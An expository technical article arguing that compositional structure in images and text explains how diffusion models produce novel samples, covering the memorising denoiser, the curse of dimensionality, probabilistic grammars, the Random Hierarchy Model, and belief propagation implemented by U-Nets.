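# Compositional structure in images and text as an explanation of how diffusion models generate new samples

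## How diffusion models generate, and why new output needs explaining

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images, text or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It does this with a neural network that has learned to clean up corrupted copies of examples from a collection called the training set. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and to the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho and colleagues published in 2020.

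Most of what diffusion models produce is new, meaning it matches no training example. This is odd because the training problem has an exact solution for any finite training set, and that solution can only reproduce the training examples. One proposed explanation is that images and text have compositional structure. Textures, objects, words and phrases recur across examples and combine according to a limited set of rules, and the network learns these parts and rules instead of whole examples.

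### Images: noise, denoiser and score

To a computer an image is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and so a single point in a d-dimensional space. The forward process corrupts it by adding Gaussian noise:

x = y + σn

Here y is the clean image, n is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and σ is the noise level. As σ grows, the picture fades until x is practically indistinguishable from pure noise. Many versions also shrink the image towards zero as they add noise, which changes the formulas only by a rescaling. The version above follows *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022).

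At each training step, the program picks a clean image y and a noise level σ, adds noise to the image to get x, and gives x and σ to the network. The network, called a *denoiser*, is trained to make its output D(x; σ) as close to y as possible in squared distance. It cannot recover y exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same x. The output with the lowest average error is the mean of those images, each weighted by its probability given x. At high noise, nearly any of the images could have produced x, so this mean is blurry. When Karras and colleagues computed it exactly for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it approached the average of the whole dataset.

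The denoiser also determines the *score*, the quantity that most of the theory uses. Write p(x; σ) for the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. The score is the gradient of log p(x; σ), the direction in which the density rises fastest in relative terms. An identity known as Tweedie's formula ties the two together:

score(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

So the score is the vector from the noisy image to the denoiser's estimate, divided by the variance of the noise. A network that denoises well has learned the score without computing the density.

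Sampling, the generation of a new image, starts from pure noise at a large σ. The sampler computes D(x; σ), chooses a lower noise level σ′, and moves the sample part of the way towards the estimate:

x′ = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x; σ)

Halving the noise level σ moves the sample halfway to the network's current estimate of the clean image. The sampler then computes a new estimate from that point and repeats the process until σ reaches zero. Early steps settle the overall layout, and later steps fill in detail. The original DDPM needs about 1,000 steps, but Karras and colleagues cut this to 35 network evaluations per image by choosing the steps more carefully. Some samplers also add a little new noise at each step.

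### Text: random replacement and masking

Text needs another kind of noise because nothing lies halfway between two words. Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of K entries. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) describes the two standard forms of corruption, both of which act on each position independently. Under uniform corruption, a token keeps its value with probability α and is otherwise replaced by a random draw from the vocabulary. Masking works the same way but uses a special blank symbol as the replacement. As α falls from 1 to 0, more of the tokens are replaced. "The cat sat on the mat" might become "the cat seven on lamp mat" under uniform corruption and "the cat ▢ on ▢ mat" under masking. The masked version shows which tokens are missing, and the visible ones are all correct, whereas any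 token in the uniform version could be wrong.

For text, the denoiser outputs a probability for every vocabulary entry at each position, and it is trained to put high probability on the original token. The score is a gradient, which discrete text doesn't have, so text models instead use a ratio that measures how many times more probable the corrupted text becomes when one particular token is changed to another. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (Müller, Gonon and colleagues, 2026) describes this ratio as the discrete analogue of the score. Sampling starts from random tokens or a row of blanks and replaces them over many steps.

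Masking dominates in large language models of this type, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), partly because training then amounts to filling in blanks. One drawback, which Müller and colleagues point out, is that the standard sampler cannot revise a token once it has revealed it. Google's DiffusionGemma, a current text diffusion model with 25.2 billion parameters, refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces around 20 tokens for each pass through the network (Thakoor, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026), whereas a conventional language model writes one token at a time.

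Two network designs recur in this literature. A *U-Net* passes an image through layers of decreasing resolution and then back up, with shortcuts between layers of equal resolution. Its basic operation, convolution, applies the same small filter at every position. A *transformer*, the usual choice for text, uses attention, which lets the output at each position draw on every other position. Either design can take *conditioning*, an additional input, such as a class label or a caption, that the generated image should match.

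### The exact solution copies the training set

Suppose the training set consists of N images y₁, …, y_N. During training every noisy input comes from one of these N images, so they are the only candidates the denoiser has to average over. Gaussian noise turns yᵢ into x with a probability density proportional to

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − yᵢ‖ is the distance between the two. The training loss splits into a separate problem for each x, namely to choose D so that Σ wᵢ ‖D − yᵢ‖² is as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ wᵢ (D − yᵢ) = 0, and therefore

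D(x; σ) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is the *memorising denoiser*, which Karras and colleagues derive in an appendix. It is a weighted average of training images, and anyone with the training set can compute it without training a network. When σ is large compared with the distances between images, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the dataset mean. When σ is small, the nearest training image has almost all the weight.

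The smallest case that shows the consequence has one dimension and two training points, at −1 and +1. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, uses it as a starting point. The formula gives

D(x; σ) = (exp(−(x−1)²/2σ²) − exp(−(x+1)²/2σ²)) / (exp(−(x−1)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x+1)²/2σ²))

Expanding the squares leaves a common factor exp(−(x²+1)/2σ²), which cancels. What remains is (exp(x/σ²) − exp(−x/σ²)) / (exp(x/σ²) + exp(−x/σ²)), which is tanh(x/σ²). At x = 0.1 and σ = 1 this is about 0.10: the two training points have weights of 55% and 45%, and the estimate barely favours either. At the same x with σ = 0.2 it is 0.99, because the point at +1 now has more than 99% of the weight. Following the sampling rule from x = 0.1, and halving the noise each time, shows where the sample goes:

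| Noise level σ | Sample x | Estimate D(x; σ) | Weight on +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.999 | 99.95% |
| 0.125 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.0625 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last step, to σ = 0, moves the sample to +1. A sample starting at x = −0.1 would have ended at −1, and only one at exactly 0 stays between them.

The same thing happens with thousands of images in thousands of dimensions. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the mechanism as a positive feedback in which a training image gets more weight as the sample approaches it, and so pulls the sample more strongly. A shorter argument, which doesn't depend on this mechanism, is that sampling with the exact score reverses the noising process, which began at the training images, so sampling has to end at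 them. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) compares the result to nearest-neighbour retrieval.

Text behaves the same way, with one exception. In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) derived the exact solution for both kinds of corruption. With uniform corruption, the weight of a training text depends on its Hamming distance from the corrupted text, which is the number of positions where the two differ. Each differing position divides the weight by 1 + αK/(1 − α). For a vocabulary of K = 1,000 tokens and α = 1/2, that factor is 1,001, so a single extra mismatch nearly eliminates a text's influence. They proved that taking finer steps can make the probability of generating anything outside the training set arbitrarily small. In their numerical check, with vocabularies of two to eight symbols, every run ended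 on a near-copy in which fewer than 1.2% of the tokens differed from the nearest training example.

With masking, the exact solution looks up the training texts that agree with every visible token. If the sampler reveals one token at a time, at least one training text always matches, so the finished output is a copy of a training text. The sampler can produce new text when it reveals several tokens at once and draws each independently. Suppose the training set contains two phrases, "red wine" and "blue sky". If the sampler fills two blanks at once, the first token is equally likely to be "red" or "blue" and the second is equally likely to be "wine" or "sky", so half of all outputs are "red sky" or "blue wine". These phrases are new only because the sampler drew the two words independently, and the same process would produce nonsense just as readily.

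### New output has to come from a structured error

If the exact solution to the training objective copies the training data, then a model that generates something new has not found that solution. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that a diffusion model is original because it fails to achieve its training objective. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, where a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data, whereas a diffusion model cannot do both. Real networks, for text as well as images, can end up copying if they train long enough on few enough examples.

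Marion and Wu separate *novelty*, the absence of copies, from *fidelity*, the match between the outputs and the true distribution of the data. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, so avoiding copies is not enough. Copying the training data gives high fidelity without any novelty. A model that has both at once needs explaining.

The example with two points shows why this is hard. Suppose a network learns a flatter function than tanh(x/σ²), so that some samples end near 0. Whether those samples are good depends on where the data came from. A sample at 0 is a mistake if −1 and +1 record the outcomes of a coin toss, but it is a valid third position if they are two positions of a car on a road. The training set is identical in both cases, so the correct answer cannot be determined from it. The form of the error must therefore come from something else, such as the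 design of the network or the course of training, and it must suit the data. Chen asks which kind of "imperfection" is desirable and suggests smoothing of the score, while Kamb and Ganguli point to locality, the restriction of each pixel's update to nearby pixels.

There is good evidence that the error is systematic. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, trained U-Nets and transformers on two non-overlapping halves of a dataset, then gave the models the same starting noise. Early in training, the models produced nearly identical images. Random errors would have made the images differ. The agreement means that the outputs reflect something the two halves had in common, not the particular images in either. It does not prove that the images are faithful to the true distribution, since separate networks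 can share a bias.

### The curse of dimensionality

Collecting enough data to avoid this problem is infeasible, because the training images would have to lie so close together that copying them amounted to sampling the true distribution. Dividing each axis of the space into ten intervals gives 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two, and 10^d in d dimensions, so a training set with at least one example in every cell has to grow exponentially with d. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

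Statisticians have a sharper version, which holds for every possible method. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that, by a classical result called Stone's minimax rate, estimating a function of d variables with s derivatives to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−(2s+d)/s) samples in the worst case. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is about 300 samples for d = 1, ten million for d = 10 and 10^52 for d = 100. A CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels square in three colours, has d = 3,072, for which the formula gives 10^1538 samples, while the dataset has 50,000 training images.

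*Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) proves that diffusion models attain the best possible rate for smooth densities, and that this rate still worsens as d grows. Assuming more smoothness helps very little. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) calculates that even a modest rate, with the error shrinking as n^(−1/4) for n samples, can require a density that is smooth up to its ninth derivative. Under Stone's formula, the same rate requires s = d/2, which for CIFAR-10 means more than 1,500 derivatives. Text presents a similar problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of length twenty.

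These worst-case results cover every distribution in a broad class, most of which look nothing like photographs or sentences. A distribution with more structure can be far easier to learn. For example, if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the large space, the 2023 proof gives a rate that depends on the dimension of the surface. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, list other structures for which theorists have avoided the exponential dependence on dimension, including mixtures of Gaussians and distributions that factorise across spatial scales. But such results tend to rest on strong assumptions, and *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) states that existing theory falls short of explaining how well diffusion models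 work in practice. Hunt and colleagues still call the escape from the curse of dimensionality "a fundamental mystery".

An explanation of novelty must therefore identify a property of images and text that makes them learnable from the number of examples that exist, and show that a network trained to denoise learns that property instead of the individual examples. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large models do not copy because training stops long before they would begin to, and they regard what the models learn before that point as the pressing question. Compositional structure is a natural candidate for this property because a small number of parts can form many combinations. For example, ten positions with ten possible parts each give a hundred parts to learn and ten billion combinations, so a training set can show every part many times while containing almost none of the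 combinations.

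## What "compositional" means, and the hypothesis in five premises

In the compositional explanation of novelty, a *part* is any feature that recurs across samples, and a *composition rule* is a regularity that determines which parts may combine into a larger part. *Compositional generalisation* means combining known parts in valid ways that did not appear in training. The clearest examples of parts and rules still come from linguistics.

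### Grammars, phrase books and patterns

Chomsky (1956), in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, treated a grammar as a theory that extends a finite set of observed sentences to an infinite set of grammatical ones. He gave a small fragment of English as an example:

- Sentence → NP VP
- VP → Verb NP
- NP → the man, the book
- Verb → took

The arrow means "rewrite as", NP stands for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. Rewriting "Sentence" until only English words are left gives four sentences, including "the man took the book" and "the book took the man". The noun phrase is a reusable part, since the grammar defines it once and uses it both before and after the verb. With 100 noun phrases and 100 verbs, the same scheme would have 202 rules and a million sentences. Adding a rule that puts sentences inside other sentences, as in "if S1, then S2", removes the limit on the number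 of sentences. Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), credited this idea to the nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that a language "makes infinite use of finite means".

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made a related argument that doesn't depend on infinity. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book can learn any entry without the others. But no real speaker of English knows how to say "John loves the girl" without also knowing how to say "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity* and explained it by the parts and structure the two sentences share, a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. They noted that vocabulary is not systematic, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". They concluded that the mind cannot be a neural network of the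 kind then under study, except perhaps one that implements a system of symbols. The memorising denoiser is like the phrase book, because each training example is a separate entry.

The mathematician Ulf Grenander developed pattern theory, a counterpart for images and other data, in works such as *Foundations of pattern analysis* (1969). MathWorld's *Pattern Theory* summarises the 1993 form of the theory. Elementary pieces called generators join into configurations under "bond" rules, and a probability distribution over the configurations describes how the data vary. For example, a generator might be a short piece of outline, and a bond rule might make neighbouring pieces meet end to end.

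Linguists choose the parts of a grammar themselves, whereas a diffusion model receives only pixels or tokens. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, proposed a definition that needs no list of parts. Their running example is a computer program, whose reusable parts are the functions in a library. Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each of two fragments, a and b. Within either fragment, defining a function for a single use would save nothing, but in the joined program a shared function makes the code shorter. They measure the new compositional structure as

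K(m_ab | m_a, m_b)

where m_a, m_b and m_ab are the libraries that compress each fragment and the whole best, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the joint library from the two separate ones. This quantity is close to zero if fragment b only makes further use of a's library. It is also close to zero if the fragments are unrelated and their libraries simply sit side by side. Neither repetition nor sheer size therefore counts as composition. K cannot be computed exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues work with approximations. The same reasoning applies to a training set: a wheel becomes worth treating as a part when a second picture contains one.

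### Three kinds of composition

Researchers use the word "compositional" for three things. The first is layering within a single sample, where letters form words and words form sentences, or edges form eyes and eyes form faces. The second is recombining attributes of a single object, such as colour and shape. The third is generating an image with more objects than any training image contains. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) calls this *length generalisation*.

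A fair test is similar for all three. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines it as one in which every part and every rule also occurs in training, but none of the combinations do. For example, a system that translates instructions into actions might train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left". "Jump twice and turn left" is then a fair test, but "crawl and turn left" is not, because "crawl" is a new part.

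Composition also differs from interpolation and extrapolation, which concern the values of one attribute. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Asking for a radius of 12.5 tests interpolation, and asking for 25, which is outside the training range, tests *extrapolation*. For pairs of attributes, such as colour and shape, they laid out all possible combinations in a grid and trained on only some of them. The fraction they trained on is the *coverage*, and each combination they left out is a *held-out combination*. They made sure every individual value appeared in training, since otherwise a failure might only mean the model had never seen the colour or the shape. They call success on held-out combinations "compositional interpolation", but a blue square does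 not lie between other examples the way 12.5 lies between 12 and 13.

### Two senses of "new"

A generated sample can be absent from the training set for two reasons. It may be a sample that the distribution behind the training data could have produced but didn't, or a combination that this distribution never produces.

If the ten billion combinations in the earlier example are equally likely, a training set of a million samples contains at most 0.01% of them. A model that had learned the distribution perfectly would almost always generate a combination that is not in the training set but still belongs to the same distribution.

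Now suppose that a third of the training images show a red circle, a third a red square and a third a blue circle. A perfect model of this distribution would never generate a blue square, however much data it had. A model that learned the frequencies of colours and shapes separately, and combined them independently, would generate a blue square one time in nine. But it would also generate red circles four times in nine instead of three, so it would match the training distribution less well. The training objective therefore penalises the independence that produces the missing combination. But if the model takes captions, it could respond to "blue square" in any way and still get a perfect training score, because that caption never occurs in training.

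Success at producing new samples from the training distribution therefore does not show that a model can produce combinations outside it. Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, point out that most theory of generative models covers only samples from the training distribution. They study generation outside that distribution, using training data in which hidden factors shift one at a time. With two factors, the training data centre on (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the task is to generate data centred on (a, a). With 20 factors, a model would have to generate about a million combinations from 21 such training conditions. They prove that a generative model of a different type from diffusion can do this, provided that the training conditions shift every factor and the map from factors to data is well behaved.

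Ordinary diffusion models have no such guarantee. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the score. A network learns the score from noisy training examples, so its estimate can be accurate on average but badly wrong where those examples are rare. To generate a new combination, the sampler may have to rely on the score in those regions.

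The two senses are easy to confuse because companies rarely publish their training data. Bradley gives the example of "a photograph of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks". A convincing picture looks like a new combination, but the training set may well have contained cats eating sushi. Experiments with synthetic data avoid this problem, but they differ in which sense they test. Favero and colleagues drew their training strings at random from all those allowed by a synthetic grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, so every valid new string their models generated was new only as an unseen sample from the same distribution. Experiments that leave some combinations of attributes out of the training data test the other sense.

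### Four hard cases

A *blue banana* is a held-out combination if the training data contain blue objects and bananas but no blue bananas. If the data contain a few, the combination is rare rather than held-out. A blue banana is valid under the rule "any object can have any colour", but not under a rule about how fruit looks in photographs. A model given the caption "a blue banana" should follow the first rule, but a model that generates photographs of fruit without captions should almost never produce one.

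When a model trained on images of at most three circles generates five, this can be composition or extrapolation, depending on what form the request takes. If the request is the number 5, the model has to handle a value outside its training range, so Sethi and colleagues class eight or nine circles as extrapolation for models that saw two to seven. If the request is a list of five positions, each seen in training, the model can apply a familiar rule, "put a circle at each position", more times than before. Bradley argues that there is no reason to expect a model to do this, since a network can fit images of one to three objects in many ways. Only some of Bradley's models did, even among those trained on the same images.

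A *hand with six fingers* is a new arrangement of familiar parts. Each finger has the right joints and a nail and joins the palm correctly, so the composition is valid at the level of the finger. It fails only at the level of the hand, which should have five fingers. Favero and colleagues predict that models with too little data or training will make errors of this form, with correct details but an incorrect whole. A test of compositional generalisation therefore has to check validity at each level separately.

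"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. He thought it fair to assume that no two of its words had ever occurred together, yet English speakers read it with normal intonation, while they read "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as a list of unrelated words. *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously* (Jahn, 2002) quotes a later passage in which he wrote that "grammatical" cannot be identified with "meaningful". A text model that produced the sentence would have generalised the rules of syntax correctly without having learned that ideas can't have colours or sleep. As with the hand, whether the model counts as having generalised correctly depends on which rules the test covers.

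### The five premises

The explanation of novelty by compositional structure combines five claims, and each could fail while the ones before it hold.

1. *Images and text consist of reusable parts that rules combine in layers.* The main alternative is that simpler statistics account for the data. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, compares layered grammars with Gaussian models, which contain only the correlations between pairs of pixels or tokens. In a Gaussian model the large-scale structure varies most, and a network learns it first. In a layered grammar the network learns small parts first and large ones later. If real models learned global structure before local detail over the course of training, that would count against the premise. (The order within one sampling run is a separate matter.) Favero also contrasts grammars with mixtures of Gaussians, which have classes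 but no parts. If an image changes class when a model partly noises and then denoises it, a grammar predicts that details of the old image will reappear in the new one, and a mixture does not. Real language is certainly more complicated than the grammars in this research. Its trees have irregular shapes, one sentence can have several structures, and some rules depend on context. These facts limit what the simple grammars can show, but do not refute the premise itself.

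2. *A denoiser can represent the rules.* The premise would fail if an accurate denoiser for layered data needed a network of impossible size. It would also be in doubt if large networks kept breaking the rules after training on unlimited fresh data, although the training method could be at fault there. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to neural networks belongs here, since it concerns what a network can represent and not how much data it needs.

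3. *A network can learn the rules from a feasible number of samples.* Favero and colleagues stress that this does not follow from the previous premise, because a network may be able to represent a rule that training never finds. The premise would fail if the number of samples grew exponentially with the size of the image or text. Polynomial growth is necessary but may not be enough: for a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, a requirement of d^10 samples would come to about 10^35. Chomsky doubted that statistics could help at all, since counts of short word sequences rule out many good sentences and admit many bad ones. The reply from Favero and colleagues is that a learner can group words, and then phrases, by the contexts in which they occur. "Green" and "colorless" both appear before nouns, so a learner can treat them alike even if it has never seen them together.

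4. *Training finds the rules before it memorises the examples.* A network large enough to learn the rules may also be large enough to store the training set. The premise would fail if copies appeared before valid new combinations did, or if the two always appeared together. Favero and colleagues stopped training once the error on separate validation data levelled off or began to rise. Their results therefore show what a network learns when someone stops it in time, and how long that interval lasts is a further question.

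5. *The novelty of real models comes from these rules.* All the other premises could be true of a synthetic grammar while Stable Diffusion or a large text model produced new output in some other way. Evidence against this premise would be a simpler mechanism, such as mixing local patches or smoothing the score, that predicted the outputs of real models equally well without any knowledge of larger parts. An intervention would be more decisive. If researchers could disrupt a network's representation of the parts and it went on producing equally good new samples, the rules could not be the cause.

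The premises account for new samples from the training distribution. Explaining combinations that the distribution never produces requires one more assumption, about the form of the rule the network learns. "Any colour can go with any shape" and "any colour can go with any shape, except blue with square" both fit a training set without blue squares. Only a network that learned the first, more general rule could draw a blue square.

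## A grammar as a model of data, and denoising as inference on its tree

Nobody knows all the rules behind photographs or English prose, so nobody can check a generated sample against all of them or compute the ideal denoiser for comparison. Researchers therefore test the premises on artificial languages whose rules they choose.

### From a grammar to the Random Hierarchy Model

A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG) consists of visible symbols, hidden symbols, a start symbol, rules that replace one hidden symbol with a string of symbols, and a probability for each rule. Chomsky's fragment of English becomes a PCFG once its rules have probabilities. If a noun phrase becomes "the man" with probability 0.7 and "the book" with probability 0.3, then "the man took the book" has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. "Context-free" means that every rule replaces a single symbol, so the choice of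 rule doesn't depend on the neighbouring symbols.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduced the *Random Hierarchy Model* (RHM), a PCFG whose trees all have the same shape. Every hidden symbol becomes a string of exactly s symbols on the level below, so after L steps there are s^L visible tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. The rules are drawn at random once and then kept fixed, and no two hidden symbols can produce the same string. The hidden symbols are *latent variables*, since they generate the tokens without appearing among them. The m strings that one latent variable can become are *synonyms*.

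Here is a small instance with L = 2, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2. The symbol at the top of the tree, the root, is X, Y or Z:

- X → P Q or Q R
- Y → R R or Q P
- Z → P P or R Q

The symbols on the middle level become pairs of tokens:

- P → a b or c a
- Q → b b or a c
- R → b c or c c

To generate a string, pick a root at random and then pick a rule for each hidden symbol. Two possible results are:

- X → P Q → c a b b
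- X → Q R → b b c c

These two strings have the same root but differ at all four positions, while changing only the second token of "c a b b" gives "c c b b", whose root is Z. Overall similarity between strings is therefore a poor guide to their hidden structure. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the RHM lacks the smoothness that many other ways of avoiding the curse of dimensionality depend on, and that for some parameters its data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface either.

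Counting the valid strings is easy. There are v choices for the root, and every hidden symbol in the tree, including the root, then has m rules to choose from. The tree has 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) hidden symbols, which adds up to (s^L − 1)/(s − 1). Different choices always give different strings because no two hidden symbols share a string. The number of valid strings is therefore

v · m^((s^L − 1)/(s − 1))

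The small grammar has 3 · 2³ = 24 valid strings, out of 81 possible strings of four tokens.

From here on, the running example is a larger instance with L = 4, s = 2, v = 6 and m = 4, which *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses for its experiments. Its strings have 16 tokens and its trees have 15 hidden symbols, so there are 6 · 4¹⁵ ≈ 6.44 billion valid strings. The grammar has only 96 rules, 24 for each of its four levels. Training on 20,000 strings, about one in every 320,000 valid ones, was enough for the paper's models to generalise.

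Only 0.23% of all 16-token strings are valid. This percentage depends on the *rule density* f = m/v^(s−1), the fraction of possible s-symbol strings that the rules use at each level. In the running example, the rules use 24 of the 36 possible pairs, so f = 2/3. If f were 1, every string would be valid.

### Filling in a blank

Suppose a string from the small grammar has its last token masked and reads "c a b ▢". The ideal denoiser gives each possible token its probability, given the visible tokens and the rules. Listing all the valid strings and keeping those that match would give these probabilities, but the running example has 6.44 billion strings to search. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) instead uses *belief propagation*, an algorithm that passes probabilities, called messages, up and down the tree. The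 algorithm is exact whenever the graph is a tree.

The upward pass starts from the tokens. The pair "c a" can only have come from P. The pair "b ▢" is either "b b", from Q, or "b c", from R, and the pair alone gives no reason to prefer either.

The downward pass starts from the root, which is equally likely to be X, Y or Z before any tokens are taken into account. Two rules produce P as the left symbol, X → P Q and Z → P P, so the right symbol must be Q or P. Of these, only Q can produce a pair that begins with b, namely "b b", so the missing token is certainly b. Given only its immediate neighbour, b and c were equally likely, and the more distant pair ruled out c.

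With another token masked, so that the string reads "c ▢ b ▢", the answer is no longer certain. The left pair may now come from P, as "c a", or from R, as "c c". The messages for the middle level are:

| Symbol | Left pair, judged from "c ▢" | Right pair, judged from the rest of the tree | Right pair, judged from "b ▢" | Right pair, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
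| R | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the middle column, Q gets twice the weight of P or R because it can follow either P (in X → P Q) or R (in Z → R Q). We combine the two estimates for the right pair by multiplying them and rescaling the results to add up to one. The last token is therefore b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. The full list of valid strings confirms this, since exactly three fit ("c a b b", "c c b b" and "c c b c") and two of them end in b.

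In general, the upward message for a hidden symbol y adds up one term for each of its rules y → x₁ … x_s:

up(y) ∝ Σ up(x₁) · up(x₂) · … · up(x_s)

The downward message for a first child x₁ adds up one term for each rule that puts x₁ in first place, whatever the parent y:

down(x₁) ∝ Σ down(y) · up(x₂) · … · up(x_s)

The other children follow the same pattern. Multiplying the two messages at a node and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each symbol there. In the running example, the two passes involve about a thousand terms in total.

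Other kinds of noise change only the messages at the bottom of the tree. Under uniform corruption, a token observed as "b" starts with a high probability for b and small ones for the alternatives. For example, the string "c a b c" is invalid because its two pairs come from P and R, and no root produces P R. At low noise, belief propagation gives nearly all the probability to the three valid strings that differ from it by one token: "c a b b", "c a a c" and "c c b c".

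Unlike the memorising denoiser, which is exact for the training set, this denoiser is exact for the true distribution. If "c c b c" were the only training string that fitted "c ▢ b ▢", the memorising denoiser would always fill the last blank with c. A sampler that uses belief propagation and fills one blank at a time generates all three strings equally often, two of which are absent from the training set. If it filled both blanks at once and independently, it would produce the invalid "c a b c" one time in nine, for the same reason that parallel sampling can produce "red sky".

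Belief propagation gives an exact answer, so it also lets researchers separate the properties of the data from the errors of a network. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) uses it in place of a trained denoiser for this reason.

How much noise the hidden symbols can withstand depends on the rule density f. Suppose each of the s children of a symbol has a small probability δ of being wrong. A wrong child changes the string, and with probability about f, some other parent could have produced the changed string. The error then goes undetected and moves up a level, so the parent is wrong with probability about s · f · δ. Small errors shrink from level to level if sf is less than 1 and grow if it is greater than 1. Sclocchi and colleagues derived this threshold by averaging over the random rules. In a ten-level grammar with sf = 1/2, they found that the probability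 of recovering the root falls suddenly at a particular noise level, while the symbols near the bottom become uncertain gradually. They also looked for this pattern in photographs. The running example has sf = 4/3, so errors grow on the way up, but four levels are too few for small errors to grow much.

### Why latent variables make the problem smaller

To predict the first token of a string in the running example, a denoiser that works directly on tokens has to take 15 others into account. Suppose that these 15 are all visible. A denoiser that knows the latent variables then needs only four symbols:

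- token 2, which shares a parent with token 1
- the latent variable above tokens 3 and 4
- the latent variable above tokens 5 to 8
- the latent variable above tokens 9 to 16

The grammar is context-free, so tokens 9 to 16 can affect token 1 only through the latent variable above them. Replacing a string below that variable with a synonym leaves the prediction for token 1 unchanged. In a general tree, the path from a token to the root passes through L levels, with s − 1 siblings at each. Favero and colleagues therefore conclude that the number of inputs to the prediction falls from s^L − 1 to (s − 1)L.

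Fifteen tokens from a vocabulary of six can form 470 billion strings, though not all of them are valid. Replacing the tokens with four symbols leaves at most 1,296 combinations. In a tree with eight levels instead of four, eight symbols would replace 255 tokens. When many tokens are noisy, the latent variables are uncertain too, so the four symbols become four lists of probabilities, which are the upward messages.

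A denoiser benefits only if it can work out the latent variables, which it isn't given. The argument therefore shows how learning the rules would help a network, but not that the network will learn them.

### What a U-Net can compute

The two passes of belief propagation resemble the descending and ascending halves of a U-Net. Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, proved this correspondence. In his construction, each step down in resolution moves up one level of the tree and combines the messages of several children into one for their parent. Each step back up in resolution moves down one level, sending each child a message that depends on its siblings' upward messages. The network computed those earlier, and the U-Net's shortcuts carry them across. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the network can combine the children's messages with the simple pooling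 that U-Nets already use.

The width of the required network grows in proportion to d · 18^L/ε for d tokens and an error of ε. Because L grows only as the logarithm of d, the width is polynomial in d. Mei also proves that the number of training samples needed is polynomial. In a simplified case with two symbols per level and at least three branches per node, this number is at most of order d⁸/ε⁶, ignoring smaller factors. The bound rules out exponential growth, but it does not predict how many samples real networks need, since d⁸ is already about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 81 tokens.

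The proof does not strictly cover the RHM, because it assumes that a node's children are independent given their parent and that no combination of symbols has zero probability. In the small grammar, P becomes "a b" or "c a". If its two tokens were independent, P would also produce "a a" and "c b", which the grammar forbids. The U-Nets in the construction also differ from those used in practice, because they replace the usual convolution with a small network that acts on each position separately. Still, the result makes the second premise, that a denoiser can represent the rules, much more plausible for data with a tree structure. For transformers, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites a similar construction from 2023, in which Zhao and colleagues showed that models like BERT, which read a whole text at once, can approximate the corresponding two-pass algorithm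 for general PCFGs.

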